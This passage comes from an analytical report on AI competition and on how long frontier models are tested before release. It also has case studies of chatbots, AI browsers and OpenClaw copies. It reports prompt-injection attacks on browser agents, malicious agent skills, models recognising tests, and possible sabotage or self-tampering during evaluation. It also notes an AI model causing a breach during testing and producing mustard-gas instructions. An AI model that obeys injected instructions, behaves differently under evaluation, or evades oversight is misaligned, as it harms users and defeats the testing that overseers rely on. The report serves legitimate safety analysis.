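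A very short gap between releases suggests that developers were working in parallel. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need to train a model with it, which Epoch supposes might take three months. GPT-5.5 can't have been a response to an announcement made 16 days earlier, though the announcement might have affected its launch date. Earlier work can also show that a developer was already pursuing the same approach. DeepSeek published GRPO, the training algorithm it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1-preview. OpenAI's success may still have persuaded DeepSeek to use the algorithm on such a large scale.

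The evidence of copying is mixed for the two kinds of product in the table. The Information reported in February 2024, eight months before Anthropic's launch, that OpenAI was developing software to operate a user's device, so Operator was probably not a copy. OpenAI's deep research tool ran on a version of its o3 model, which OpenAI must have been building before Google's launch because it announced the model nine days later. But a company could build a research product around an existing model in 53 days, so the dates don't show whether OpenAI had already planned the product or took the idea from Google.

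Distillation is harder for outsiders to detect because it takes many queries that only the original developer can see in its logs. Similar answers from two models are weaker evidence because both may have learned from the same web pages, including pages that quote one of the models.

How much distillation helps is easier to measure. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and published the results:

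| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled models kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but lost much more of its science score, especially the smallest models. A lag that looks short on a mathematics benchmark could therefore be much longer for work that needs broad knowledge. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) can be enough to distil R1, which is little data by the standards of the field. Epoch says MiniMax, one of the three firms Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have obtained 100 billion.

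Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower come close to the frontier with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The follower usually still has to train its model by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

A short gap between releases doesn't rule out distillation. The blogger ignacyr recounts in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* that in 2026 the director of the White House science office accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5 but gave the public no proof. Moonshot answered that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too little time to train such a model. That is a good argument against Moonshot having trained the whole model on Fable 5's answers, but a weaker one against its having added some of them at the end of training. The MIT researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast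 Company Middle East that much recent progress comes from further training of existing models. Public evidence doesn't settle whether Moonshot distilled Fable 5.

None of this tests the second link, that rivalry makes firms copy faster, because cheap copying would also produce short lags.

### Suppliers and users

A capability can reach many suppliers in months and still take years to reach most of its potential users. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this is the usual pattern. Organisations have to change how they work before a new technology is much use to them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to change their layout.

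Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI use to spread most slowly where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in the company's own tests, but researchers found that in practice it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious about the next tool.

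Business surveys fit the argument fairly well. The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. Over roughly the same months, at least five models led Epoch's index, one after another. If firms kept adopting AI at that pace, half would use it by about 2031, though adoption of new technologies often speeds up.

A hasty release does less harm if use spreads slowly, because people can find and fix many of the faults while the product still has few users. In the test for premature release, slower spread lowers *H*, the harm that another week of testing would prevent. It also lowers *B*, because fewer people lose anything by waiting.

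The reply is that consumer and coding tools are the relevant case, and they spread much faster. Someone can start using a chatbot in a minute, and a programmer can often try a new coding tool without waiting for the rest of the company to reorganise. OpenClaw's many users also didn't need approval from a body like a hospital committee. The Census question can easily miss such individual use because it asks about the business, not each employee. In a survey of over 2,000 Americans, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, half of employed AI users used it for their jobs.

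Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between trying a tool and relying on it. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. This limited use is a good reason to doubt quick effects on the whole economy, but it is less reassuring about faults that can do damage the first time someone uses a product, such as an agent uploading its user's passwords.

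It takes very few people to misuse a new capability. Criminals also have little reason for the caution that slows hospitals down, because they lose almost nothing when an attack fails and can try again. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, so even people without specialised hardware don't wait long for similar capabilities.

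Slow adoption can even help attackers when defenders are late to install a fix. In October 2026, Epoch researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes in Firefox's public source code into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce.

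## Records of how long AI models are assessed before release

Since late 2024, outside testers of leading AI models have mostly had between three working days and three weeks before launch, based on the schedules that are public. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. The contrast suggests that competition has shortened testing, but the records are incomplete and measure different things, and testing can get shorter for other reasons.

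### Documented testing times

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected testing times from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research, miclchen spot-checked it, and the list advises readers to check the originals. Two entries come directly from the developer, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-4.5, METR, a research organisation that tests how much models can do on their own, also reports that it received a version a week before release.

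| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch | miclchen |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Individual experts | About 2.5 months before launch | miclchen |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
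| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | AISI | A week or less | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
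| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days | miclchen |

The first two rows aren't comparable with the rest. The figure for GPT-4 is measured from when OpenAI started looking for experts, and nobody has published how long any of them had access to the model. The figure for GPT-4o is the part of a longer testing period that fell before launch, and individual testers may have had much less time.

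Assessment times have not declined steadily since o1-preview. METR's time with OpenAI's models went from six days to about three weeks, then to two weeks. AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from a week or less to eight days with Opus 4.5, then to three working days with Opus 4.6. If the eight days were consecutive, they included six working days, so AISI had half as long with Opus 4.6. Neither series is long enough to establish a trend.

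The list is also a biased sample, because it can include only tests whose length someone disclosed. For example, Anthropic's summary of its cyber tests on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, mentions testing by AISI without giving its length. Testers may also get different amounts of time with the same model. CAISI had a week with Opus 4.6, while AISI had three working days. And a week's access may involve much less than a week's work. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of trying to make the model misbehave.

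These figures leave out the developer's own testing, which usually starts earlier. For example, Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and described its safety evaluation of the model as the most comprehensive it had attempted. The table therefore shows that outsiders often get a small part of the assessment window, but not whether the whole window has shrunk.

### Twenty business days

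The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of that minimum.

GPT-5 is the only model in the table from o1-preview onwards that may have met the standard. METR first received a version of it on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the launch on 7 August. METR tested it for three of those four weeks, and it is unclear whether METR's access lasted until launch day.

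Twenty days is a rule of thumb, however, and a small update may need less. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, also suggests 20 days for "substantially novel systems". Charnock and colleagues point out that longer testing has drawbacks. The developer needs staff to oversee it, the launch may be delayed, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the testers have examined an outdated version.

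The last of these problems was small for Opus 4.5. AISI tested an early version, which Anthropic later compared with the released version. The released version refused fewer harmless requests and mentioned being tested somewhat more often, but Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour, which AISI had been testing for.

### What a tester can't do in three days

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. In that time they can run existing tests and try simple ways of getting round a model's safeguards, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed.

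In its three days of work on Opus 4.6, AISI looked for signs that the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally, and compared the results with those for two earlier models. It found no sabotage. AISI had already built software for such tests by the time it examined Opus 4.5, which presumably saved time. But it tried only a limited number of scenarios, all about safety research, and warned that a model might sabotage such work extremely rarely, or only when confident of not being caught.

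Rare behaviour is hard to find quickly because it can take many trials to observe. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one interaction in a thousand. A tester who runs 300 independent trials has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, and one who runs 3,000 has a 95% chance. More computing power and a higher usage limit may make the extra trials possible without adding days, but a tester on a shared connection with a usage cap may have no way to speed up.

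More trials don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. When AISI showed the models pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, Opus 4.6 identified the simulated one 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 72% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of AISI's interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5, so a tester who relied on such remarks would have thought the newer model was less likely to recognise a test.

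Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of misalignment, received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the launch on 5 February. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial new experiments. Because those would have taken a significant amount of time, Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic launched the model without one. In a summary written with Anthropic, Apollo said that its tests should not count for or against the model. It is unknown whether Apollo would have produced a formal assessment with four more weeks.

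Short tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Results depend partly on the software that gives the model tools and instructions, and good software takes time to build. On one test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with experimental software as with Anthropic's standard set-up. For the same reason, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes its results as probable lower bounds on the model's abilities.

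Some faults are found only with a new kind of test. While assessing Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a small set of tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen instead of exchanging text. In one, it put detailed instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet. Such failures had been absent or much rarer in text-only tests. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same tests, but it had already been on sale for weeks. A longer assessment of Opus 4.5 might have caught this fault, but not if the extra time had been spent on more text-only tests. Anthropic judged that none of the problems it found in Opus 4.6 was serious enough to stop the release.

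Deeper access can partly compensate for short testing periods. If testers can see the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, they need fewer trials to estimate how often it will give a dangerous one. But Charnock and colleagues add that the most useful kinds of access often take longer to use, and that a tester with a few days may not finish reading the extra documents a developer provides.

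### Testers' accounts

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had just days. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites one tester from the same report, who said this was a time to be more cautious.

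The report also criticised what OpenAI tested. OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models for misuse such as making biological weapons, which can show how much help a determined expert could get. It had reportedly done this only for older, less capable models. It also tested "checkpoints", versions saved before training finished, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

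OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the process more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard required the specially trained versions. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR had at least 15 days to test o3, so "just days" can't describe every tester's experience. Other testers may well have had less time, as they did with Opus 4.6. It may also be that the six months for GPT-4 covers the whole testing period, while the days for o3 cover only a single tester's share. The report is therefore good evidence that some testers felt rushed, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's testing had shrunk from six months to a few days.

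More than a year later, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported similar complaints about the whole industry. Some unnamed testers said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. That fits the latest entries in the table better than those from mid-2025, when METR had about three weeks.

The testers also complained about money and access. They often share one connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Harder tests cost more to build and run. A company asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a tougher cyber benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten could cost up to $1 million before any testing.

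### Is rivalry the cause?

According to the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is direct testimony that rivalry shortened testing, but testers know more about how long a test lasted than about why the company chose its launch date. At least four other explanations for the shorter testing are plausible.

With good automated testing software, a tester can do in a day what used to take weeks. In one audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic launched 20 AI agents at a time to probe the model, collected their findings, and repeated this about 50 times, for a total of around 1,000 investigations. If the work done per day has risen that much, a shorter testing period is weak evidence of less thorough testing. Automation helps less when someone has to invent a new experiment, as Apollo would have had to.

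Tests may be shorter because releases are smaller and more frequent. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and a test of twenty business days would have taken up more than a third of that time. If each model differs only a little from the last, testers can reuse earlier work and need less time for each. But a company may release models more often because its rivals do, in which case rivalry is still shortening the tests by making releases more frequent.

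A developer that sends versions of a model to outside testers during training needs less time for testing at the end. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that outside testing should move to that earlier stage because a misaligned model could do harm before release. Axios cites the July 2026 breach of the software company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during safety testing. If testing moves earlier, the time spent on it just before launch will become a worse measure of how long the whole assessment takes.

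Short testing times may also come from having too few outside testers with too little leverage. METR and AISI account for nine of the twelve rows in the table, and with more models to examine and more expensive tests to run, they may have to spend less time on each model. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary, and that this results in short testing times. Even a company with no rivals could give outsiders only a few days if nothing obliged it to give more.

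Opus 4.6, which had the shortest testing time in the table, came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The shared date suggests a race but doesn't prove one, since the test would have been just as short if both companies had fixed the date months earlier. For GPT-5.5, an imminent launch probably wasn't what limited SecureBio to eight days of testing, because SecureBio finished on 9 April 2026 and OpenAI launched the model two weeks later.

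Developers need time between the end of testing and launch to fix what testers find. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that model's launch. A few days may be enough to adjust a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again. When the time before launch is fixed, more testing leaves less time for repairs, so the longest possible test isn't always the most useful.

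Anthropic discloses that its own staff also worked "under time pressure", using Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. A model with hidden aims could in principle have tampered with its own assessment. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, since it had found no sign of such aims, but it warned that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It didn't say why the schedules were compressed.

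Anthropic was short of useful tests as well as time. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one of its main cyber benchmarks, and Anthropic said that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. Anthropic also had a series of tests on which scores below set thresholds would show that a model couldn't do the work of a junior AI researcher. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the thresholds, so Anthropic relied largely on its own judgement and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could replace such a researcher. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, an online review of Anthropic's system card for the model, argues that capabilities are advancing much faster than Anthropic can maintain its formal testing procedures. The simulations of investment in testing described earlier predict that competition will leave developers with inadequate tests like these, but tests would also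 fall behind if models improved faster than expected.

### What companies have written about rivals

The clearest evidence that rivals affect how cautious a company is comes from two safety policies. One is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that a model with dangerous capabilities must have. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

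OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected system raises the risk to everyone, which limits how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent. This repeats the argument about marginal risk, which is weaker if the rival's system is less capable or harder to get. The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than its rival's, but if several developers each stayed just above the least careful one, they could all end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

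Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

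Anthropic, a leading developer, states in its policy that its decision to pause would depend on having a lead. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, but it doesn't prove that the model is right.

OpenAI's clause is about safeguards and Anthropic's is about pausing, not the length of tests, so a company could use either one and still test for 20 business days. The policies make it more plausible that rivalry shortens testing, since a company that would relax its safeguards because of a rival might also test for less time. But they don't show that this has happened, or that either company has acted on what its policy permits.

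For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Almost none of the companies acknowledged the risk that racing to deploy AI would compromise safety. The sample excludes several leading AI developers because they aren't publicly listed. Companies may also manage risks that they don't mention in public.

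### Expert ratings

Many experts think competition is among the most serious AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

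The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6% on average (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at about 7% if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

That was one of the largest falls for any of the 24 risks. The experts may consider competition relatively easy to manage, or the risk may have fallen further because it started higher. The researchers note that their study can't separate the two explanations. They also didn't define the practical efforts, so one expert may have imagined an international treaty and another a few industry standards.

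The experts' probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts also rated only risks they knew well. When all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most often chosen.

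The ratings have a more basic limitation as evidence on whether rivalry shortens testing, because the experts worked from the definition in *The AI Risk Repository*, which includes the assumption that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. That definition also covers rivalry between states, which has little to do with one company copying another's product. The written comments are more useful here, because several experts named race pressures and first-mover advantages as reasons other severe risks might occur. The ratings are estimates of how much harm would follow if competition does weaken precautions, which records of testing times cannot provide.

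## Case reports of three AI products that rivals copied quickly

Unlike records of testing times, a product's public failure can sometimes show what a longer test would have caught, because people can then identify the fault and find out who already knew about it. Three kinds of product that rivals launched within months of each other left enough evidence to try this: chatbots from the search companies, browsers with a built-in AI agent, and OpenClaw. For each one, the questions are when someone first showed the capability, when rivals shipped their own versions, which hazards people knew about by then, what assessment the companies did, what harm followed, and whether a longer assessment would have prevented it.

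### Chatbots for search, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft unveiled a chatbot inside its Bing search engine the next day, 69 days after ChatGPT's release. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

Google and Microsoft had both worked on chatbots before ChatGPT came out. Google had shown one called LaMDA in 2021 without releasing it widely. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India since 2020. It was also OpenAI's main investor and ran Bing chat on an OpenAI model. Both companies therefore already knew how to build a chatbot when ChatGPT's popularity showed them that the public wanted one and gave Google a reason to fear for its search business.

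People at both Google and Microsoft knew the main hazards. The *New York Times* reported in April 2023 that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop Bard's launch because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Ethicists at Microsoft had raised similar concerns about chatbots months earlier. Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard before launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that one had received potentially fatal scuba-diving advice. Google had 80,000 employees help test Bard, and both companies initially limited access through waiting lists.

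Bard made a factual error in a Google advertisement before anyone outside the company could use it. It claimed that the James Webb telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so years before. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing chat insulted some users in long conversations, and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each.

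Longer testing would probably have prevented the trouble with Bing chat. Users found the problem within days, the remedy was simple, and a participant in the Indian trial had already complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude. A simple fact-check would have caught the error in Bard's advertisement. But more weeks of testing would not have stopped Bard from stating falsehoods, because Google's staff had already found the problem and nobody knew how to fix it. The recorded harm is mostly embarrassment and a fall in a share price, so even if Bing chat was released too early, the stakes were low.

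### AI browsers and a flaw that nobody can fix

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched the Comet browser on 9 July 2025. Comet contains an agent that can read pages, click links and fill in forms for the user, including on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI launched a similar browser, ChatGPT Atlas, 104 days later, on 21 October. Atlas probably wasn't a response to Comet, because Reuters reported the day Comet launched that OpenAI planned to release its own browser within weeks, and OpenAI had offered a browsing agent since January. If the Reuters report was right, OpenAI took longer than it had planned.

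Agents of this kind are vulnerable to prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page in the same form, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to read. An attacker can therefore put an instruction on a page or in an email, and the agent may follow it as if the user had written it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests, in which a malicious email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

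OpenAI knew about this weakness when it launched Atlas. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already disclosed such a flaw in Comet before the launch. The day after the launch, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, publicly called prompt injection an unsolved problem. In October, Fortune (2025) quoted the programmer Simon Willison's complaint that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch everything the agent did.

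OpenAI says it had been building defences long before the launch, and it kept testing afterwards. By December it had trained a language model to attack the browser agent by trial and error in simulation. This automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist them and gave it to all Atlas users, about two months after launch. Waiting for this tool would have given the first users a sturdier product, but still not a safe one, because OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

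*AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the security firm LayerX had tested six AI browser tools and got all of them to leak sensitive data, and that most of the makers had not yet fixed the problem. In August, researchers from another firm, Zenity, presented more than 20 security problems in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In one demonstration, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, a malicious calendar invitation took over a whole computer through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. Google patched everything Zenity reported to it, while the other companies said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't think them worth fixing.

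Atlas may have been among the better-protected products. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that the researchers thought it had the strongest protections of the tools they tested, although SC Media singled out Google's Chrome instead. A web page could still make Atlas message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. Its safeguards stopped it from completing a purchase on Amazon until the researchers had it ask Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, OpenAI scheduled Atlas for retirement on 9 August 2026 and moved its browsing features and strengthened protections into the ChatGPT app.

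Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations. The demonstrations show that harm is possible, but not that it has happened. Criminals may have used similar attacks without anyone noticing.

Testing is of limited use when everyone already knows the flaw. A company that waited for a complete fix might wait forever, and the disadvantages of the delay would keep growing. The practical choice was how much access to give the agent in the meantime. OpenAI lets people use the agent without logging in to their accounts, and has it ask for confirmation before some actions, such as sending an email. Withholding Atlas would have protected only people who didn't switch to Comet, though that could still have been a lot of people, since ChatGPT had far more users than Perplexity.

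### OpenClaw and the rush to copy it

Peter Steinberger released his agent in November 2025 as Clawdbot. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) recounts that it became Moltbot in January after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a code-sharing site where starring a project is roughly like bookmarking it.

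MiniMax launched MaxClaw, a cloud version of OpenClaw, in late February, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi Claw was another early copy. Zhang, in *Zhipu, ByteDance, Other Chinese Internet Giants Launch OpenClaw Versions*, reported that ByteDance launched ArkClaw and Tencent launched WorkBuddy on 9 March, and that Zhipu launched AutoClaw the next day. Alibaba was offering one-click installation, and Huawei, Meituan, NetEase and others had versions too. Tencent was still testing QClaw, which lets people control OpenClaw from WeChat.

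Zhipu's shares closed almost 13% higher on the day it launched AutoClaw. Tencent's rose 7.3% and Alibaba's 3.7%, so investors were buying Chinese AI shares generally, and AutoClaw can't explain all of Zhipu's rise. But a manager who saw these gains might well have concluded that a month's delay would cost the company a rise in its share price as well as sales.

Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a demonstration prompting copies, since most of the products used OpenClaw's own code. It is harder to tell whether rivalry made the firms faster, because a company that sells access to a model would want the income from agents even if it had no competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* puts agents' use of tokens, which companies charge for, at five to thirty times that of a chat. TechNode reports that after launching Kimi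 Claw, Moonshot earned more abroad than in China for the first time.

Local governments also subsidized adoption. A development zone in Hefei offered OpenClaw projects up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in computing vouchers. American companies compete hard too, but the Council on Foreign Relations describes them as slower to offer such agents to consumers. This suggests that rivalry alone doesn't explain China's speed.

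The timing looks more like a race. At least four large companies launched products between 9 and 12 March. They may also have been following the crowd, but companies that do so on little information should stop when bad news arrives, and these didn't. Gordon notes that the Chinese AI company SenseTime announced its own OpenClaw integration on 12 March, two days after an official security warning. This is only weak evidence against herding, because few companies would cancel a finished product at two days' notice.

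### What was known about OpenClaw by March

Security researchers had examined OpenClaw closely before most of the copies appeared. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 73 security advisories, each describing a specific flaw, between 31 January and 16 February, and 150 more by the end of the month. Some described ways for an outsider to run commands on the user's computer.

OpenClaw's add-ons were another known danger. These "skills" are packages of instructions and code that teach the agent new tasks, and anyone could publish them. On 5 February the security company Snyk (2026) announced that it had scanned 3,984 skills and found that 534 of them, or 13%, had at least one critical problem, such as malicious code, a suspicious download or a hidden instruction to the agent. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, describes the audit in full.

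The 13% rate describes only ClawHub, though The Wire China and others have applied it to both ClawHub and skills.sh. Snyk scanned everything on ClawHub but only the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, where it found almost no critical problems. The rate is also based on what automated scanners flagged. The researchers confirmed by hand that 76 skills, or 1.9% of the total, were malicious. A separate audit, *ClawdPwned*, judged 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious, which is also 1.9%. That is still a high rate for software that can read its user's passwords.

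Chinese authorities issued warnings during the rush. On 10 March, the day Zhipu launched AutoClaw, China's computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) issued an alert about OpenClaw that covered weak default settings, hidden instructions on web pages, accidental deletion of emails and malicious add-ons, according to Liao and Chen's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (2026). The next day, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees couldn't use it even on personal phones connected to the company network, while other notices only required prior approval. The central bank also issued a warning, according to Tom's Hardware's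 *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published security guidelines for OpenClaw. They told individuals to run it on a separate device or inside an isolated virtual machine, and called on cloud providers to carry out security assessments (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). By then, ArkClaw had been available for almost two weeks and MaxClaw for at least three weeks.

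The companies did take some precautions. Liu Xiao, who ran the Zhipu department responsible for AutoClaw, said that its installer avoided exposing the agent to the public internet, restricted which folders it worked in, and added reminders and limits for important operations. These safeguards are not evidence of testing, and the companies seem to have published little about how long they tested. Tencent can't have had much time to test QClaw, because it developed the product in about two weeks.

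### Were the copies safer than the original?

Some of the copies didn't run on the same computer as the user's files, which had been one of the original's worst features. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) describes versions from Baidu and Alibaba that run the agent in an isolated cloud environment. An agent there can't erase documents that exist only on a laptop, and a beginner can't leave the laptop open to intruders by choosing the wrong setting. But if the user connects the agent to an email account, it can still leak or delete the emails. Engineers at ByteDance's cloud division cautioned that moving to the cloud doesn't remove the risk unless the provider isolates the agent properly and keeps records of what it does.

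Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tested the original and five copies with 205 dangerous tasks, such as searching for passwords or installing a hidden way back into the computer. They recorded how often each agent carried out the task:

| Agent | Where it runs | Dangerous tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | Cloud | 16% |
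| OpenClaw (original) | User's computer | 19% |
| ArkClaw (ByteDance) | Cloud | 30% |
| Kimi Claw (Moonshot) | Cloud | 41% |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu) | User's computer | 50% |
| QClaw (Tencent) | User's computer | 55% |

Four of the five copies did worse than the original, partly because they used different language models. The original's 19% comes from tests with a model that often refuses. When Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw on Kimi K2.5, the model behind Kimi Claw, it carried out 50 of the 205 tasks, compared with 84 for Kimi Claw. The model therefore explains some of the gap between those two products, but the software that Moonshot put around it apparently also made Kimi Claw do worse.

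The test also does not measure what the agent could have damaged. Many of the tasks, such as listing a computer's network connections, are routine for an administrator, and on an isolated machine they may reveal nothing worth stealing. The cloud copies may therefore be safer than their scores suggest. This argument is weaker for AutoClaw and QClaw, which run on the user's computer, though Tencent puts a protective layer around QClaw. In the tests of sending data to an outsider, QClaw complied 80% of the time and Kimi Claw never did.

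### Harm from OpenClaw, and whether testing would have prevented it

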